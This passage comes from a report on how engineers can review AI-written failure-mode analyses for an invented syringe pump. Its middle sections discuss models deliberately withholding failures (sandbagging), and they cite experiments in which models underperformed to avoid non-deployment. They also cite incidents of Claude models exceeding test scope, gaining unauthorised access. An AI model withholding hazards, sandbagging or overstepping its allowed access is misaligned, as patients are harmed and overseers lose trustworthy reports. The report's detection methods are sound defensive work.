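The models were much less useful for deciding which failures mattered. They gave the 79 failure modes an average risk priority number of 110, about three times the experts' figure. Their ranking barely matched the experts' ranking, scoring 0.53 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer who finds an omission shouldn't rely on the model to decide whether it is serious.

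### How much depends on the model

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Samuel Tetteh's team gave five models the same instructions and settings and had them apply STPA to an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 named an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o named an average of 45. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 fell between those two.

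This spread is striking because the tool makes each model consider four types of error for every command it has listed. The models probably differed in which controllers and commands they listed beforehand, or in how readily they dismissed an error as not applicable. The tool also recorded eight cut-off answers from DeepSeek V3 as "not applicable", with a note in its log. Anyone who relies on such an analysis should check whether a "not applicable" entry reflects a judgement or a technical fault.

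Repeating the analysis with the same model reveals little of this. The team reran four of the five models with different random seeds, and in eleven of twelve comparisons the standard deviation of the counts was at most 12% of their average. An engineer could easily take these consistent counts to mean that the model had found everything, even though another model might name several times as many items.

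Rewording the system description can also add or remove more than 30 entries. The team had models analyse the STPA tool itself, using three descriptions of the same components. A 66-word description led to 60 unsafe control actions, a 227-word one to 48 and a 490-word one to 80, so more detail doesn't reliably produce a longer analysis.

A longer list isn't necessarily more complete. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many of the 183 entries were real and distinct, or how many a good analyst would have found. Still, a difference of four to one means a company can't assume one model's recall figure applies to another.

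Collier and colleagues compared lists of failures from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. They found some overlap, but each list also had useful entries that the others lacked, and none was complete. They recommend combining the lists, though they found doing so by hand very laborious.

### Why an expert list is a poor answer key

When evaluators score a model's table T against an expert list E, they usually treat E as if it contained every real failure mode. They measure |T ∩ E| / |E| instead of the true recall, |T ∩ F| / |F|, where F is the set of all real failure modes. A real failure mode missing from both T and E doesn't affect their figure.

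Suppose that experts list 60 real failure modes for the syringe pump and the model's table contains 48 of them. The measured recall is 80%. If the pump really has 120 failure modes and the model found no others, its true recall is 40%. But if the model also found 30 real ones that the experts had missed, its true recall is 65%, and a strict evaluator would count those 30 as mistakes. (All of these figures are invented.)

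The measured recall can therefore be too high or too low. It's more likely to be too high when the model and the experts overlook the same failures, which they often will, since models learn from documents that experts wrote. If the experts all assumed that the alarm would have power, comparing the model's FMEA with theirs can't show that the model made the same assumption.

Incident records are a better test because they don't depend on what the analysts thought of. Shebl and colleagues used them to find the omitted doses. For consumer products, evaluators could use recall notices, which report failures such as hammer heads coming off and blind cords strangling children. Recall notices work only for products that resemble existing ones, and a popular model may have been trained on the same notices. Evaluators can also compare two independent lists and use the size of their overlap to estimate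 how many failure modes are missing from both.

None of this gives a reliable base rate for machine-written FMEAs. The hospital teams' results suggest a starting point, since each team missed 40% of what the two found between them, and more if we count what both missed. A company that hasn't yet measured its own model on similar products could sensibly assume that a machine-written table is missing at least as much. This assumption is cautious, but it rests on one small study, and the true figure could be quite different for a pump.

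### Which failures are most often missing

The studies cover different systems and use different methods, so they can't support a ranking. But a few kinds of omission come up repeatedly.

Models often leave out the conditions that make a failure dangerous. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard assessments from the car industry. Each of the 3,000 cases in its collection involves a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. A model receives details such as the speed and road layout and must describe what could happen. Most models did very well at naming the people at risk, but the best model scored only 0.20 out of 1 for reproducing the causal chain and circumstances in the experts' description. The models typically left out curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic.

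The models may not have been given some of the details they left out. In one example, the experts described a downhill road and a car 33 metres ahead, while the model mentioned the car but not the slope or the distance. The scenario as printed includes the distance but not the slope. The benchmark also supplies the malfunction in every case, so it can't show whether a model would have identified the malfunction on its own.

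Rating a hazard too low can have much the same effect as leaving it out, because the hazard gets no special safety requirements even though it stays in the document. Carmakers sort hazards into safety levels from A to D, and those below A need only ordinary quality control. When Wu and colleagues gave the models a few worked examples in the prompt, the models rated below A 14.9% of the hazards that experts had rated A to C. This rose to 41.0% when the prompt also told the models to write out their reasoning.

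Combined problems are another weak point. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models sensor readings and asked them to assess the danger. The models were almost perfect when a single reading exceeded its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and still below their limits. This was a monitoring task, and the models included the small Llama 3.1 8B, so the result is only indirect evidence about FMEAs. Clegg and colleagues found that GPT-4 could trace the effects of a shared cause such as a loss of power or hydraulics. If someone asks, a model might therefore recognise that a flat battery stops both the pump's motor and its alarm, even if it leaves that row out of its first draft.

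Models have also tended to list broken parts when the analyst wanted dangerous states of the whole system. In a satellite example from MIT PSAS's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT listed failures of components such as the onboard processor, with a confident explanation that it had followed the STPA guidelines. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking when used alone and didn't follow up on their own earlier answers. This lack of follow-up could directly cause omissions if a hazard comes up in one step and is left out of the next.

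Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. They used ChatGPT to analyse the safety of emergency braking and of a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that it may be inadequate without human help but could outperform human experts if people design the process carefully.

An FMEA is supposed to list failures of parts, so this tendency does less harm there than in STPA. But it could still hide a case such as a nurse entering the right dose rate for the wrong patient.

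The evidence is mixed on whether machine-written analyses leave out backup systems and safety devices. GPT-4 left out the emergency brake, but one of Collier's experts was surprised that ChatGPT had included the failure of safety devices. Checking that every safeguard named in a table has its own rows takes little effort, so a reviewer may as well do it.

The human teams had particular trouble spotting things that people fail to do. The hospital teams overlooked omitted doses, and the experts on the radiotherapy software didn't list the possibility that nobody was responsible for checking the outlines on the scan. Models did suggest that possibility, so they may help find this kind of gap. For the syringe pump, a reviewer could start by asking who replaces the ageing battery, and what happens if everyone thinks it is someone else's job.

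## Ignorance, low effort and deliberate withholding

The pump's FMEA has no row for the alarm losing power, and there are three possible reasons. The author model may not know that an alarm can fail in this way. It may know this but have stopped looking before it got to the alarm. Or it may have thought of the failure and left it out on purpose.

It's hard to say what a language model "knows", so this section uses a definition that people can test. A model knows of a failure mode if at least one prompt that doesn't give the answer away would get the model to name it. If no such prompt exists, the omission comes from ignorance. If the same request with more time or a higher length limit would get the model to list the failure mode, the omission comes from low effort. An omission is deliberate if the model leaves the failure mode out because of what listing it would lead to, such as the hospital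 rejecting the pump.

Some omissions in published tests look like low effort, such as the emergency brake that GPT-4 included only after further prompting. Others look more like ignorance. The model that reported on aircraft engine faults did much better once its prompt included knowledge from the FMEA, although such a prompt would also help a model that already had that knowledge but had not used it.

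Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently had a low-effort omission of its own. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent's search, which led to a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and the company noticed only in August, while collecting files for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Readers of the July announcement could not have spotted the gap, because all three incidents in it were real.

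### Why the reason matters

A table with a missing row looks the same whatever the reason. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If T is the table, then

P(withheld | T) / P(ignorant | T) = [P(withheld) / P(ignorant)] × [P(T | withheld) / P(T | ignorant)].

If a model that withheld the alarm row would write the same table as one that had never thought of it, the last fraction is 1, and reading the table does not change the odds. A reviewer then needs other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or a second table it wrote under different conditions.

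Why a row is missing affects what the reviewer should do next. If the model stopped early, running it again with a larger budget or taking it through the pump one part at a time should produce the missing rows. If it lacks information about the failure, repeating the request won't help, and the information has to come from another source, perhaps a service technician or a file of old complaints.

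Neither more time nor outside knowledge works reliably against a model that deliberately withholds failure modes. Given more time, the model can add 50 minor rows and still leave out the alarm. An outsider can supply only the failures they happen to know about, and the model can accept those rows while withholding others. If the model also produced the design, it may have information about failures that no outsider has thought of yet.

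Withholding would also change which rows are missing. The two English hospital teams missed many failures too, but they didn't choose what to omit in order to get a process approved. A model withholding rows for that purpose would have most reason to omit severe failures, especially those its reviewer was unlikely to think of. Its table might lack very few rows and still be more dangerous than the hospital teams' lists, so the rate at which honest analysts miss failures is a poor guide to the risk from withholding.

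In practice the three reasons overlap. The author model might consider the alarm, recall the ground rule that power is available, and drop the row. That could be an honest use of the rule or a convenient excuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind recent security incidents involving the company's models. It says the company had already described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and test results. A reviewer should probably treat an omission caused by motivated reasoning like a deliberate one, since a model with more time can also find more excuses.

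### What sandbagging means

Deliberate underperformance by a model is usually called sandbagging. Teun van der Weij and colleagues gave the word its current meaning in AI research, strategic underperformance on an evaluation, in 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which van der Weij's team instructed a model to answer a question wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under control instructions. This showed that a model can sandbag when told to, but not that it would do so unprompted.

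The worry at the time was that a model might hide a dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, and that its developer would release it thinking it was harmless. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) reports a test of whether this behaviour could survive safety training. Researchers trained a model to sandbag, and its performance on a test of dangerous capabilities fell to 36.1% of normal. Training it not to hide its abilities restored its performance to 95.6%.

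Holding back on safety work is a different problem. The company is relying on the model to find the faults in a syringe pump, so the harm comes from the poor work itself, not from the model's ability. Holding back is also harder to measure here, because nobody has a normal score for the FMEA of a new pump. Anthropic's researchers knew their model's normal score, so they could tell that their retraining had worked.

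Another of the 2024 experiments is closer to the FMEA case. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade how harmful other conversations were, and secretly asked it to rate them all as harmless without making a second model suspicious. Claude lowered the scores, but the second model became more suspicious. That model was watching the whole process, whereas an FMEA reviewer may see only the finished table.

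Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately assesses the threat of "diffuse sandbagging", which means underperformance spread across many pieces of work.

### Why omission is hard to catch

To hide the alarm's weakness with a lie, the author model would have to write something like "the alarm has its own battery". A reviewer could check that against the circuit diagram in a few minutes, and a false sentence about the model's own design would be hard to explain away. If the model leaves the row out instead, every sentence in the table can be true. If someone later notices the gap, the model can write that it didn't think of the alarm, which will sound plausible because models often do miss things.

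Multiple-choice tests can catch a person who feigns ignorance. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is below one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this method to detect feigned memory problems, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to small language models. When told to underperform, the models favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the right ones, so the method is unreliable even on multiple-choice tests. It can't work on an FMEA, because an open-ended list has no score that guessing would produce.

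Models may find it harder to sandbag when writing code. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to make models underperform. On coding tasks, models stated in their reasoning that they intended to do badly, then wrote correct code anyway. The paper suggests that having to produce code that runs gives some protection. An FMEA lacks this protection because a table with a row missing is still a valid table.

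### The Boeing precedent

People have misled safety regulators in a similar way. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight control software called MCAS, which earlier 737s lacked. According to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, a faulty sensor reading made the planes' noses pitch down, and the pilots couldn't regain control. The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing concerns what the company told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. One FAA group decided how much extra training pilots needed before moving from an older 737 to the MAX. Two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived that group through "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions", and the group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information. Boeing estimated that it saved $243.6 million by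 not having to provide full simulator training, and the Justice Department fined it the same amount.

The case was about pilot training, not an FMEA. But the missing facts weren't secret within Boeing. Other employees had told the FAA staff judging whether the plane was airworthy that MCAS now operated in a wider range of conditions, and the FAA's training group could have learned this from those colleagues. A reviewer of a machine-written FMEA might likewise compare it with what the same model has written for other readers, such as the pump's repair manual or software tests.

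Boeing accepted the facts in 2021 and again in the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). In a statement reported by Inside Defense, the company said its two pilots had intentionally failed to inform the training group. But in 2022 a jury acquitted the only one of them to stand trial. Even prosecutors, who can demand emails and question witnesses, find it hard to prove that a particular person left something out on purpose.

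### Motives, and how strong the evidence is

A model might withhold a failure mode to get its own design approved. Summerfield's team describes a similar situation in an experiment where researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research. The model also learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A model writing a failure analysis could face a similar choice if it learned that a pump with too many severe failure modes would never reach a hospital. In the experiment, though, the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat.

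There is more recent evidence that models will do harmful things to complete a task. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its usual cyber safeguards. A similar model told to get a pump through design review might leave out a row that could delay approval. That is speculation, because the model in these tests took actions it shouldn't have, and nobody was checking whether it left things out of a report.

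Training could supply another motive. A model rewarded for short reports may learn to stop early, and one rewarded for reports that customers like may learn to leave out bad news. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers have often seen models exploit badly specified rewards. This supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that any current model writes incomplete FMEAs for this reason. A model could also pick up such a habit without any plan to deceive, which would be closer to low effort.

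None of these studies shows a model that knew of a failure mode and deliberately left it out of an FMEA. Many experiments on sandbagging use models that researchers have told or trained to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), for example, used models that did badly unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password, and describes this as an imperfect proxy for strategic sandbagging. Summerfield's team warns against reading too much into such results. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and didn't test more ordinary explanations. For an FMEA, those explanations are ignorance and low effort, which are enough to account for the omissions described so far.

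Current models also seem to be poor at hiding what they do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and in computer logs. In the experiment with prompts designed to cause underperformance, the models' reasoning included explicit statements of 99.3% of their decisions to sandbag. But Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models that relied on hints researchers had given them mentioned those hints only 20% to 30% of the time. A reviewer should therefore ask for the author model's reasoning along with the table, but shouldn't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that nothing was withheld.

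The evaluation group METR has examined the broader question of how far anyone can rule out hidden misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

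That is only modest reassurance for someone reviewing an FMEA. Limited capabilities are a reason to expect that a model won't cause a catastrophe, which would take a lot of skill, but they are a much weaker reason to trust its table, because leaving out a row takes almost no skill.

METR's review also contains a small example of how omissions can mislead. Anthropic had kept some examples out of the public version of its report, and after seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to keep such details private, but someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. The review itself was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusions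 changed.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. This was METR's main concern in its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation. A model that could tell a practice pump from a real one might write a full FMEA for the practice pump and a shorter one for the real pump.

### Comparing two framings

One way to look for withholding is to give the same model the same design twice but change who it believes the designer is. In an invented example, specialists spend months testing the AI-designed syringe pump and confirm 40 failure modes. The reviewer, working alone beforehand, had found 20 of them. The company then compares the author model's FMEA with one written by a fresh copy of the same model, which was given the design documents and a note saying that another firm designed the pump.

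| Who wrote the FMEA | Listed, of the 20 the reviewer could find | Listed, of the 20 the reviewer could not |
|---|---|---|
| Author model | 19 | 8 |
| Fresh copy, told the design is someone else's | 19 | 17 |

The fresh copy had the same training as the author model, so the author model should know about any failure mode that the copy lists from the same documents. Ignorance can therefore explain at most three of the 12 omissions in the author model's last column. The author model did as well as the copy where the reviewer could have noticed an omission and much worse where the reviewer couldn't, as one would expect if it withheld failures that nobody would miss.

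The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each failure mode were an independent trial, a difference at least as large as 8 against 17 would occur by chance only 0.8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But rows in one table aren't independent, since a model that skips the battery may omit several rows at once. The company should run each version perhaps ten times before it reads much into the gap.

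The omissions may also have innocent explanations. The failures that the reviewer missed are probably harder to find. Both versions listed nearly all the easy ones, so a model that put in less effort would miss more of only the hard ones, which would produce the same table. The note about another firm may have caused the extra effort, because people usually ask for a review of someone else's design when they want criticism. To test whether difficulty explains the omissions, the company could pick some difficult failure modes that the reviewer does know about and mention the reviewer's expertise in the prompt. If the author model lists those but still leaves out equally difficult ones that the reviewer doesn't know, difficulty doesn't fully explain the omissions.

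The comparison also changes two things at once. The author model wrote its FMEA after a long design session, which may have left it with assumptions such as the alarm always having power, and it also knew the design was its own. The fresh copy saw only the documents. To separate the two effects, the company needs a third version, in which a fresh copy gets the same documents and a note saying that it designed the pump itself. If this copy lists about 17 of the hard failure modes, the design session is probably why the author model listed fewer. If it lists about eight, believing the design is its own seems to matter, though the cause could still be overconfidence and not an attempt to deceive.

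Someone should also check how each version groups failures into rows. If the author model put three battery failures in one row and the fresh copy gave each its own, part of the gap comes from how each one counted the failures.

Finding no gap wouldn't rule out deliberate withholding either. The model might withhold the same rows under both framings, recognise its own style in the documents, or detect that the company is testing it. Questioning the model in other ways may recover more of the information it has.

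Whatever the cause, the reviewer can add at least nine real failure modes to the FMEA straight away. If neither version listed the remaining three, the reviewer will have to find them somewhere other than this model's first answers. On a real project, without the specialists' list, the reviewer wouldn't know those three existed.

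## Listing every place where a failure could occur

A reviewer who lists every place where a failure could occur before looking at the FMEA can see which of those places it skips. The list gives them specific items to check, which worked better than an open question in the tests on clinical notes. The usual tool is a grid whose three axes are the design's functions, the ways a function can deviate, and the phases of use. Each cell needs either a row in the FMEA or a written reason why no failure can occur there, so a missing row shows up as a blank cell.

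Safety engineers already combine lists in this way. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes functional hazard analysis, in which engineers can look for hazards by checking combinations of functions, operating modes and failure modes. The reviewer of a machine-written FMEA has to take more care over where the lists come from.

### Building the lists

The reviewer shouldn't take the list of functions from the FMEA itself. If the model left the alarm out of the FMEA, a list based on its table will probably lack the alarm too, and the grid will have no blank cells for it.

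In *Enabling Model-Based RAMS Through LLM-Driven Legacy Data Transformation*, Jun, Chagnoleau and colleagues used language models to turn an engine's old FMEA into a model of the engine's functions and connections. This took less than an hour, compared with 20 hours for an engineer. One language model scored 90% for accuracy on functions, but the team defined accuracy as the share of generated items that were correct. A function missing from the old FMEA would also be missing from the new model, and the omission would not lower that score.

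A parts list is a better place to start, because nobody can build the pump from a list that lacks a part. Even if the author model wrote the list, the reviewer can check it by taking a prototype apart. The reviewer then writes down what each part is for. A small loudspeaker, for example, has the function "call the staff". If a part seems to have no purpose, the list of functions probably has a gap.

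The parts list won't show what the software does or what lies outside the casing. In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, the FDA treats the tubing, accessories, network, patient, user and surroundings as parts of the pump system. It also asks manufacturers to describe software elements such as the alarm handler, the clock and the pump's log. A reviewer can compare their own list with these items.

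The reviewer needs two kinds of drawing to find the interfaces between parts. A circuit diagram shows the electrical connections, and the reviewer can write each one as a function, such as "tell the display how much charge is left". An assembly drawing shows where the parts sit, for example that the motor is next to the pressure sensor, which affects how heat and leaks spread. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) says that its control diagrams, which show what commands what, don't usually capture how close parts are or how a fire would spread.

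To list the phases of use, the reviewer can follow a pump around a hospital for a day. RegDesk's summary of the FDA guidance lists storage, transport, maintenance and predictable misuse as sources of hazards. Adding separate axes for users and surroundings would make the grid 12 times as large if there were three kinds of user and four settings. It's easier to account for them when defining the phases. "Moving the patient", for example, includes the porter, the lift and the battery.

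### The pump's 160 cells

For the invented syringe pump, the reviewer lists eight functions: accept the dose rate, calculate the motor speed, push the plunger, hold the syringe, detect a blocked line, call the staff, supply power and display the pump's status. Each function can be absent, too strong, too weak, intermittent or unwanted. The four phases are setting up, infusing at the bedside, moving the patient, and the time between patients, which includes cleaning, storage and servicing. That gives 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 cells.

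The reviewer then matches the FMEA's rows to the cells. The row about the flat battery fills the cell for "supply power, absent, moving the patient". Several rows can share a cell, and one row can fill several cells. The row about the worn lead screw doesn't name a phase, so the reviewer has to decide whether it covers transport as well as the bedside.

In this example, the FMEA fills 52 cells and leaves 108 blank. The blanks include all 20 cells for "call the staff", because the table lists the alarm only as a safeguard. The reviewer rules out 70 of the blank cells and writes down a reason for each. For instance, the pump can't fail to push the plunger between patients, because it holds no syringe then. The other 38 cells need analysis. Below are two of them as completed by the reviewer, with invented ratings.

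| | Silent alarm | Jerky plunger |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Call the staff | Push the plunger |
| Deviation | Absent | Intermittent |
| Phase | Moving the patient | Infusing at the bedside |
| Cause | The alarm and the motor share a battery, which goes flat | At a low dose rate, the plunger's rubber seal sticks until enough force builds up to free it |
| Effect | The infusion stops and nobody hears a warning | The patient gets no drug for some minutes, then a small surplus |
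| Existing control | None that works without the battery | The controller counts motor turns, which look normal |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 8, 5, 9 | 7, 4, 8 |
| Product | 360 | 224 |
| Next step | Give the alarm its own power source; correct the battery row | Measure the flow at the lowest permitted rate with each type of syringe |

Both score higher than the pressure sensor, which ranked first among the original three rows with 162. The jerky plunger resembles a problem with real pumps. FDA's safety page *Infusion Pumps* lists a notice about syringe pumps that have trouble keeping the flow continuous at low rates. Many of the other 36 cells may be harmless, but the reviewer won't know until someone checks them.

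The FMEA covers 33% of all the cells in the grid, or 58% of the 90 that the reviewer didn't rule out. Neither figure is the share of real failure modes that have a row, because a cell may contain none or several. The second figure is also easy to inflate, since ruling out another 20 blank cells would raise it to 74% without adding a row. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure should therefore include the list of excluded cells.

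### Tools that create the slots first

A reviewer can apply a grid to a finished FMEA, or a tool can build one in from the start. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, by Samuel Tetteh's team, describes a tool that does this for STPA. The user supplies a short description of the system, including some candidate commands. A language model then writes out the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the control structure, which sets out who or what gives each command.

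Next, ordinary code creates four slots for every command that each controller can give, one for each way a command can be hazardous in STPA. The model must either fill a slot with a specific unsafe action or explain why that type doesn't apply. For each unsafe action, the code then adds another slot, where the model writes a safety constraint to prevent it. A model that would normally stop after ten examples has to deal with every slot. An FMEA tool could do the same for every function, deviation and phase.

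Listing every place where a failure could occur can make an analysis much longer. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) tested a similar method on 100 patents. When four models were asked to describe every safety concern, they gave an average of four examples per patent. When code went through the combinations of sensor, controller, actuator and type of error, the average rose to 111. Much of that increase comes from multiplying the categories together, so it doesn't show that the models found 107 more real dangers per patent.

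Tetteh's team also ran their tool on the tool's own design. Claude Opus 4.8 listed 39 commands, which gave 156 slots, and didn't mark any slot as not applicable. It may have analyzed every slot carefully, or it may have written something plausible whether or not the slot made sense.

Some of the entries may be filler. A quarter of the slots (39) concern commands that stop too soon or last too long. The *STPA Handbook* says that this type applies only to commands with a duration. In its example of a flight crew switching off a brake controller, the entry for this type is "N/A". The commands the team lists for its tool include overriding a safety check and distributing a report, which look like single events. An override could arguably stay on too long, but it would be surprising if all 39 commands had a meaningful duration.

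Other models treated the same tool differently. The code creates a constraint only for slots that the model didn't rule out, so the number ruled out is the number of slots minus the number of constraints. GPT-4o-mini ruled out 23 of 48 slots, GPT-4o 10 of 48, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3 of 128 and Claude Sonnet 4 7 of 248. It isn't clear which model was closest to right. A reviewer who gets a table with nothing ruled out could read the entries for the type of error that should apply least often. If an entry would make just as much sense for a different command, it's probably filler.

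People write filler too. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that HAZOP teams in the 1980s tended to apply every guide word, even where the result was meaningless. They got so used to this that they often objected when someone left out a combination for good reasons. Later guidance had teams agree on the realistic combinations beforehand, which let them concentrate on what mattered. A model writing the analysis shouldn't make that selection alone, because a combination it removes at this stage never becomes a cell. The reviewer can save time by ruling out whole groups of cells, as long as the reasons stay on record.

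### When whole blocks of slots are missing

The code creates slots only for items in the model's lists, and the model still writes those lists freely. If the model leaves the alarm out of the control structure, the code creates no slots for the alarm.

The published counts suggest that this matters a great deal. The number of unsafe control actions in each single run was a multiple of four, so the counts seem to include the slots that a model ruled out, and mainly reflect how many commands it listed. Given the same description of the tool, GPT-4o listed 12 commands and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 62. For an infusion pump, Llama 3.3 70B listed about 16 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 52. Some of the extra commands may be finer divisions of the same command. But the tool dealt with every slot in both analyses of the pump, so a reader who saw only the shorter one would see no sign that anything was missing.

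A missing hazard can have a similar effect. If the model never listed "patient gets too little drug" as a hazard, it may rule out every slot that leads only to that outcome. The reviewer might notice an unsafe action that doesn't fit any listed hazard, which the *STPA Handbook* treats as a sign that the list may be incomplete.

Chen and Fleming measured how well models make the underlying lists. With a single request, the models found 66% of the components in a patent on average. Combining the answers to four differently worded requests raised this to 92%, but only 17% of the combined entries were correct. Many of the incorrect entries were different names for the same part, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". After the models checked each entry against the patent, 74% were correct, but the share of real components found fell to 81%.

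Gaps in the lists compound when the lists are combined. If a model found 81% of the sensors, 81% of the controllers and 81% of the actuators, its slots would cover only about 53% of the real combinations. If 74% of the entries in each list were correct, only about 40% of the slots would combine three real and distinct components. These figures are rough, since the averages may not hold for each kind of component, and a new design could be harder to analyze than a patent.

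A shorter list can make the FMEA look better. If the reviewer of the syringe pump had also forgotten the alarm, the grid would have 140 cells instead of 160. The 20 lost cells were all blank, so the FMEA's coverage would rise from 33% to 37%.

A reviewer is most likely to notice an unlisted function by looking outside the grid. The pump's eight listed functions don't include recording how much drug it has delivered, which a nurse starting a shift may need to know. A memory chip on the parts list that serves none of the eight functions would reveal the omission. The handbook also suggests checking that everyone in the control structure has the commands and feedback their responsibilities require. For example, a nurse responsible for the total dose needs to know how much the patient has already had. Adding the recording function to the grid creates 20 more cells.

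### Filled cells that hide a failure

A cell can list one failure and still be missing others. In the handbook's analysis of an aircraft's automatic brakes, the cell for "braking causes a hazard" contains three failures. The system could brake during takeoff, brake too weakly on landing, or brake unevenly and turn the aircraft. A reviewer who checks only for empty cells would accept this one even if it listed just one of the three.

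Boeing's assessment of MCAS, the flight control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, shows how serious this can be. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing did assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In a flight simulator, Boeing moved the horizontal stabilizer on the plane's tail as MCAS would and studied how pilots responded, regardless of what had caused the activation.

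The faulty sensor reading behind both crashes also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing hadn't simulated those warnings, and they weren't in the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed. The pilots didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. A reviewer would have found an entry for unwanted activation of MCAS, but it didn't separate activation caused by a faulty sensor reading, which made the pilots' task much harder, from activation with other causes.

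The reviewer can look for rows with a vague cause, and for functions that have only one row but can fail for several reasons. For each, the reviewer can ask whether another cause would have a different effect or need a different safeguard. For example, the pump's battery row gives aged cells as the cause. A connector that shakes loose in a lift would also cut the power, but without any low-battery warning, so it needs its own row.

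Even a careful list of unsafe actions can cover their causes poorly. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) quotes a request to make the search for causes, which "feels ad-hoc", more like the structured search for unsafe actions. A tool that fills every slot for unsafe actions may still have searched for their causes less systematically.

### Confident exclusions

"Not applicable" is an easy way to fill a blank cell, and a short, confident reason can discourage anyone from looking again. The *STPA Handbook* advises analysts to recheck these entries, and says that a safeguard isn't a reason to leave out an unsafe action, because the safeguard may fail. If the author model had ruled out a loss of power during transport because "the alarm will sound", it would have relied on an alarm that fails along with the battery.

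Giving the same reason for many exclusions is another warning sign. Suppose that 30 of the reviewer's own 70 exclusions concern the time between patients and give the reason "no patient attached". A battery that runs down in a cupboard during that time can still make the pump stop later, when the next patient is in the lift. For each of these cells, the reviewer should ask whether the pump could end the phase in a worse state than it began. Some of them will probably have to be added to the 38 that need analysis.

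Some exclusions may come from cut-off answers rather than judgements. In tests on three physical systems reported in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, cut-off answers made up about a quarter of the slots that DeepSeek V3 appears to have left as not applicable. A reviewer can find these cut-off answers by checking the written reasons and the tool's log.

### Combinations

The grid covers one function at a time, so it has no cells for failures that are dangerous only when they occur together. A pump with 40 parts has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of parts and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 groups of three. At ten minutes each, reviewing the pairs would take 130 hours and reviewing the groups of three about 1,650 hours, even if each part could fail in only one way.

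A missing combination of failures doesn't leave a blank cell for the reviewer to notice. They might notice that every row assumes the rest of the pump is working, or that a row relies on a safeguard but doesn't list what else the failure would disable. It's more practical to list what the parts share, such as a battery, a cable, a circuit board, a piece of software or the person who maintains them, and ask what would stop working if each one failed. If the pump has ten shared items, the reviewer asks ten questions instead of checking 780 combinations, and the question about the battery shows that its failure would stop both the motor and the alarm.

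This shortcut can miss unrelated faults that coincide, such as a worn lead screw in a pump whose pressure sensor also reads too low. To find these, the reviewer can start from the few most harmful outcomes and use a fault tree to work back to the combinations of faults that could cause them.

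## Checklists, guide words and records of past failures

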